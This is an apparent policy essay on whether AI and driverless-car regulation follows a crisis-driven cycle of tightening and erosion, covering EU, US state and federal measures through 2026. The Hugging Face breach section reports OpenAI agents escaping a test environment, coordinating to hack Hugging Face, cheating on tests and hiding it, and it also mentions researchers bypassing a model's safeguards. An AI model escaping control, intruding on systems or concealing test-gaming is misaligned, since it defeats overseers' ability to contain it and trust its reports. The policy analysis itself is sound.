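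Paech focuses more on managing the emergency itself. He contrasts the improvised handling of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers in 2008 with the orderly treatment of Silicon Valley Bank, for which regulators had procedures ready. The contrast is slightly overstated, since regulators decided to protect that bank's uninsured depositors over a single weekend. But improvising one decision is easier when most of the procedures already exist.

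John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, thinks governments should wait to regulate AI. In an essay quoted at length in Sooran's *Cochrane's Law*, he argues that nobody has ever foreseen the social consequences of a major technology, so early rules will probably address the wrong problems. He asks whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rules for a Boeing 737 without ending air travel. He also describes the harm done by acting on vague fears, citing Europe's near-ban on genetically modified food and the heavy regulation of nuclear power in the 1970s. He concludes, in a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, that institutions should "detect and remedy problems as they occur".

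In the Cato Institute podcast, Cochrane says that anyone who wants to regulate should document a market failure, show how a rule would fix it, and consider how the regulation itself might fail. He suspects that established developers favour regulation because they have spent enormous sums on models and want protection from competitors. If governments had the power to approve models before release, he expects they would use it for censorship.

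Cochrane and Coffee agree that regulation mostly follows experience, but Cochrane is much more confident that people will learn from it without great harm. His aviation example works because early crashes were frequent, limited in scale and possible to investigate. Gould and Van Loo put financial crises in a different class, along with pandemics and terrorism, because they are rare and very large. By Ramzanali's figures, nearly 9 million Americans lost their jobs in the 2008 crisis. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on whether the early harms from AI will be small enough to learn from. Cochrane ranks "unknown unknowns" above the familiar risks of AI. That is a good reason to distrust detailed predictions, but also a reason not to assume that the first serious harm will be small.

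*Radical Optionality* proposes a middle course in which governments avoid heavy rules for now but acquire the information and legal powers they would need to regulate later. They could do this without guessing the exact form of the harm. Legislators would still have to approve these measures in a quiet period, when Coffee expects the industry to get its way. But developers have less reason to fight a reporting duty than a licensing system.

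### Making rules last

No Congress can stop a later one from repealing its laws, so a remedy for erosion can only slow the weakening or make it more visible. Gould and Van Loo focus on keeping agencies from doing nothing. Congress can set a minimum that an agency may raise but not lower, such as one inspection of every regulated firm each year. It has set such minimums after oil spills, food poisoning outbreaks and mine collapses. But an underfunded agency can meet the minimum with superficial inspections, and Congress can lower it, as it did in 2018 when it freed many banks from mandatory stress tests.

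Congress can address missed deadlines by writing a strict default rule into the statute, which takes effect if the agency does not produce its own rule in time. When Congress did this for hazardous waste, companies could no longer gain by delaying the Environmental Protection Agency with lawsuits, because delay now meant harsher rules. The agency faced fewer lawsuits and met its deadlines. Section 956 of Dodd-Frank, on bankers' pay, had a deadline but no default, and the agencies never finished the rule. An AI default would be difficult to write because legislators know little about the field and technical rules quickly become outdated. The agency could also avoid the default by adopting a weak rule on time.

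An automatic trigger tightens a law when a stated condition is met. Gould and Van Loo suggest that extra AI rules could apply once unemployment passes a set level, or once a certain share of consumers rely on digital advisers to manage their savings. Legislators who disagree about which effects AI will have may still agree on how the law should respond if a particular effect occurs.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI law requires developers to report every incident that causes more than $10 million in damage. If an agency confirms three such incidents within twelve months, developers must have outsiders test any large new model before releasing it, starting 90 days after the third confirmation. The agency confirms one incident in February 2028, another in June and a third on 10 November. The testing requirement then begins on 8 February 2029, even if the public is no longer angry,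 and Congress does not have to vote again.

Under this trigger, a developer would have a strong reason to hide the third incident or to value the damage at $9 million to stay below the threshold, and the agency could delay confirming the incident. The trigger also requires harm to happen first, so it could not prevent an irreversible first disaster. A trigger based on tests of models' dangerous abilities could take effect sooner, but the tests would need constant updating. Gould and Van Loo are not very worried that a trigger might prove too strict, because Congress can easily loosen rules. For the same reason, however, Congress could repeal the trigger just before it took effect.

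Congress can also empower several enforcers, so that one passive agency cannot block enforcement. Dodd-Frank lets states add consumer protections to the federal ones, and a majority of states can force the federal consumer bureau to start writing a rule. Private lawsuits and whistleblower rewards can fill gaps. This works only if each enforcer can act alone, which the six agencies responsible for section 956 could not do. But independent enforcers may impose conflicting demands, and companies can then ask Congress to override the states.

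Coffee proposed a permanent watchdog outside the government. The president would appoint its first members, who would then choose their own successors, so that a change of president would not change its outlook. It would comment publicly on proposed rules, perhaps with the power to delay them for up to a year, and a levy on the industry would fund it. Coffee admitted that its influence would depend mostly on prestige and that Congress could abolish it. He did not discuss the risk that if the industry once won a majority of the seats, that majority could keep choosing members who favor the industry. This risk seems greater in AI, where many of the people with the right expertise work or have worked for developers.

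Coffee's other proposal was to have auditors, who already check companies' internal controls, also check whether a big bank's controls guarded against systemic risk. An AI version would have auditors examine a developer's safety procedures. Coffee thought the accounting oversight board could start the bank audits without a new statute, but he conceded that it would not do so under Trump. Companies also choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies, which Coffee also classes as private gatekeepers, had similar incentives when they gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities before 2008.

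Other legal scholars have tried to reduce the swings themselves. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Addressing the Regulatory Sine Curve* (2013), Wulf Kaal proposed "dynamic regulation", which would give regulators up-to-date information about each firm. One of his tools is a bond that turns into shares when a bank gets into trouble and could warn regulators before that happens. Another is the deferred prosecution agreement, in which a firm avoids trial by accepting conditions such as closer monitoring. Kaal acknowledged uncertainty about how to put these ideas into practice. The agreements also begin only after prosecutors have caught a firm doing something wrong.

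McDonnell (2013), in *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles*, considers sunset clauses, compulsory studies, automatic triggers and "regulatory contrarians", which are offices that can criticise an agency but cannot make rules. An agency can ignore its contrarian, and a sunset clause could end a good rule as easily as a bad one. McDonnell's aim is also hard to transfer to AI. He wants financial rules to tighten during booms and loosen after crashes, so that banks can lend in a recession. There is no similar reason to relax the testing of AI models just after one has caused a disaster.

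## AI rules before and after incidents, 2021 to 2026

Lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic have passed AI safety laws without waiting for a catastrophe. The most demanding is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which came into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must test and document those systems and keep them under human supervision. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Fines for the banned uses can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

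The Commission said it wanted to protect safety and fundamental rights and to stop member states from splitting the single market with conflicting rules. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a product launch rather than an incident, changed the bill considerably, and legislators wrote most of the duties on general-purpose models afterward.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, makes large developers publish their safety protocols. It also protects whistleblowers and sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, according to the California governor's office (2025). Its stated aim, as the Associated Press reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* (2025), was to stop people from using powerful models to build a bioweapon or shut down a bank system, neither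 of which had happened. A year earlier Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill by SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) reports that Wiener tailored SB 53 to win Newsom's support.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul said it built on California's law while the federal government lagged behind. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The Illinois legislature's spring session normally ends on 31 May, so lawmakers had almost certainly passed the bill before that summer's best-known AI incident.

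The EU law contradicts the forecast of early inaction. The American laws are much weaker evidence against it, because they mostly require disclosure and their penalties are small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, more than a million times as much.

### The breach at Hugging Face

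In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI then acknowledged that the agent ran on OpenAI's models, which had escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents had also found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it.

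Two federal measures that look like responses to the breach came before it. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which the government would review the most capable models before release. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the order also set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would voluntarily share software vulnerabilities. The framework was still secret on 9 September, when advocacy groups asked Trump, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), to publish it.

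The other measure, also taken in June, was binding. The Commerce Department placed export controls on two new Anthropic models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives Anthropic's explanation that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed one model's safeguards. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls within weeks. Congress did not vote on either step, and the reversal came far too quickly for fading public attention to explain it.

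### Washington's response

The White House first said it was monitoring the breach, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026). On the same day, 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require a "kill switch" in the most powerful models. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for refusing.

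California passed the first binding laws after the breach. On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Neither includes a kill switch, as LaCasse notes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, so the summer's events may have helped them pass but did not prompt them. Romano describes the same pattern in financial crises, when legislators pass proposals that already existed.

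It is not clear that the breach helped SB 813 become law. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, the bill's sponsor cites alarming news from "just this week" and a federal government "unable or unwilling" to act. The breach was nearly two months old by then. That week's news included the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction.

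Coxon's resignation also drove the most promising talks in the Senate, where Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating a bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and John Thune. People familiar with the talks told Semafor that the resignation was the main motive for the bill. A warning from one insider may therefore have moved these senators more than an actual break-in did. The draft included a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

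By then OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory safety requirements, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said in Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the parties had not agreed on a text and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

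That same day Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check them and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that some of the companies were already doing some of this. The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding" and the text left open making the steps law later.

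The breach dominated a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents the next day. The hearing's chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, fits Coffee's description of a political entrepreneur. He had already sent OpenAI sixteen questions about the incident and called the company's conduct "reckless". Sam Altman declined to testify. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause, and that he and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents.

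Two other senators at the hearing, Democrat Gary Peters and Republican Joni Ernst, warned that slowing down could give China an advantage. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that the Chinese government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Concern about competition was thus restraining legislators while the breach was still in the news, before there was any new federal law to weaken.

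The White House task force overseeing the accord adopted its charter in October and met the companies on 3 December. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That closely describes what went wrong in July, but the White House did not cite the breach as the reason. Journalists linked the accord to the summer's failures, including Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) repeats Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding", and the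 new deadlines do not make it binding.

Five months after the breach, the federal government had produced hearings, bills and promises but no binding law. This resembles the aftermath of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse. It does not yet refute the forecast of a burst of strict rules, since a two-year window would run until July 2028. Democrats are also set to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, as Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, although Trump could still veto their bills.

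### Weakening without a crisis

The EU began to loosen its AI Act before most of it applied. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. They moved the date for AI built into products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

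Dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, had asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause. Several national leaders and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had also called for a delay. The Commission's own reason was that the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies were supposed to follow to show compliance. A delay for that reason is not necessarily erosion, but it would be if the EU used the extra time to cut the duties themselves.

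The postponement fits poorly with Coffee's view that fragmented power protects EU rules from reversal. The EU took more than three years to pass the Act and about six months to agree on delaying its central part. The Commission, several governments and a broad majority in Parliament had all come to worry that Europe was falling behind in AI, so the lobbyists did not have to capture a single continental party. Fragmented power does little to slow a reversal unless the institutions disagree about it.

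His view is still partly right. The EU has postponed these duties without repealing them, and it left the duties on the most capable general-purpose models in place. The same agreement added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, a few months after a scandal over such images from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Legislators can evidently tighten one rule after an incident while loosening others in the same law.

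American states have also changed AI laws before the laws took effect. In May 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems. Governor Jared Polis openly expressed reservations when he signed it, and he and technology companies pressed for changes. The legislature first postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026, then replaced the law in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027.

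The New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After the technology industry lobbied against it, Governor Hochul agreed to sign only if the maximum fine was cut to $1 million and the ban was dropped. Much of this bargaining came before the law was final, so it is weak evidence that laws are eroded after enactment, but Coffee would expect this kind of lobbying.

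On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 AI order, which had required companies to share safety test results with the government. The change of president is enough to explain the repeal.

Republicans in Congress and the White House have since tried several times to override state AI laws. A budget bill would have banned states from enforcing them for ten years, an idea Cruz and large technology companies had supported, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His administration also proposed that Congress override these laws without creating a new regulator, according to the policy tracker AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that winning the AI race meant clearing away "bureaucratic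 hurdles" from state legislatures.

Some Democrats have been willing to negotiate over a federal override of state AI laws. Lori Trahan joined the Republican Jay Obernolte on a House draft that would suspend state laws for three years, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate's September draft would also have overridden state laws, in exchange for the new federal powers. Such a law could make AI rules stricter or weaker, depending on how well the federal government enforced it. Congress had passed no override by early December 2026.

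This weakening does not fit the sine curve, because none of it followed a crisis. Hardly any of these laws were backed by a frightened public whose attention could fade. Olson's theory fits better, because it implies the industry can soften a law at any time, and most easily when no incident has roused the public. Europe's delays suggest steady pressure from industry and competition between governments rather than a cycle.

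### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have been on public roads long enough to go through something like a full regulatory cycle. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, the most serious within one day. People had already died in crashes involving both kinds of system, but the agency was not reacting to a single disaster. It said it needed the data to spot safety problems early.

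California's strictest action did follow a particular crash. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Twenty-two days later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million under its 2021 order for leaving the dragging out of its reports.

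In 2025, NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting rule. It extended the one-day deadline to five days and stopped requiring reports of some less serious driver-assistance crashes, such as those reportable only because a vehicle needed towing. Tesla had disliked the rule, and Reuters reported in December 2024 that Trump's transition team wanted to scrap it. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy justified the new approach by citing the race with China.

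California tightened its rules again on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from running driverless cars on freeways. Fortune reported that several Waymo cars had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets. Waymo calculates that its cars are involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

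The apparent cycle in these dates combines the decisions of two governments. The federal order weakened after a change of president. California did not quietly restore Cruise's permits after public attention faded, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. California officials imposed both of the state's restrictions using permit powers they already had, so the restrictions did not depend on public anger lasting long enough to pass a law. Regulators had no comparable permit to suspend when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

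The table compares each rule with the forecast.

| Rule | What prompted it | Later change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | No incident; safety, rights and a single market | Delay of high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028 | Contradicts: strict law before an incident, weakening without a crisis |
| Colorado AI law (2024) | No major incident; concern about discrimination | Delay, then a narrower replacement | Contradicts: weakening without a crisis |
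| California SB 53 (2025) | Fear of catastrophic misuse | None so far, despite federal attempts at an override | Fits: mild law in a quiet period |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Federal inaction | Smaller fines and no ban on release, before taking effect | Fits: mild law in a quiet period |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | No catastrophe | None so far | Too recent |
| Federal order on model review (June 2026) | Not the Hugging Face breach, which came later | Framework still secret in September | Fits: voluntary measure before a serious incident |
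| Export controls on Anthropic models (June 2026) | Report of bypassed safeguards, by Anthropic's account | Removal within weeks | Contradicts: reversal too fast for fading attention |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Recent AI news and federal inaction, by SB 813's sponsor's account | None so far | Too recent |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Summer's safety failures, by journalists' accounts | Audit deadlines, still voluntary | Too recent |
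| Federal crash-reporting order (2021) | Need for crash data | Longer deadline and fewer reports in 2025 | Fits in direction, but a new president explains the change |
| California's suspension of Cruise (2023) | Dragging of a pedestrian | No return of the driverless permits before GM ended funding | Fits on tightening, contradicts on weakening |
| California's freeway ban on Waymo (2026) | Cars entering a construction closure | None so far | Too recent |
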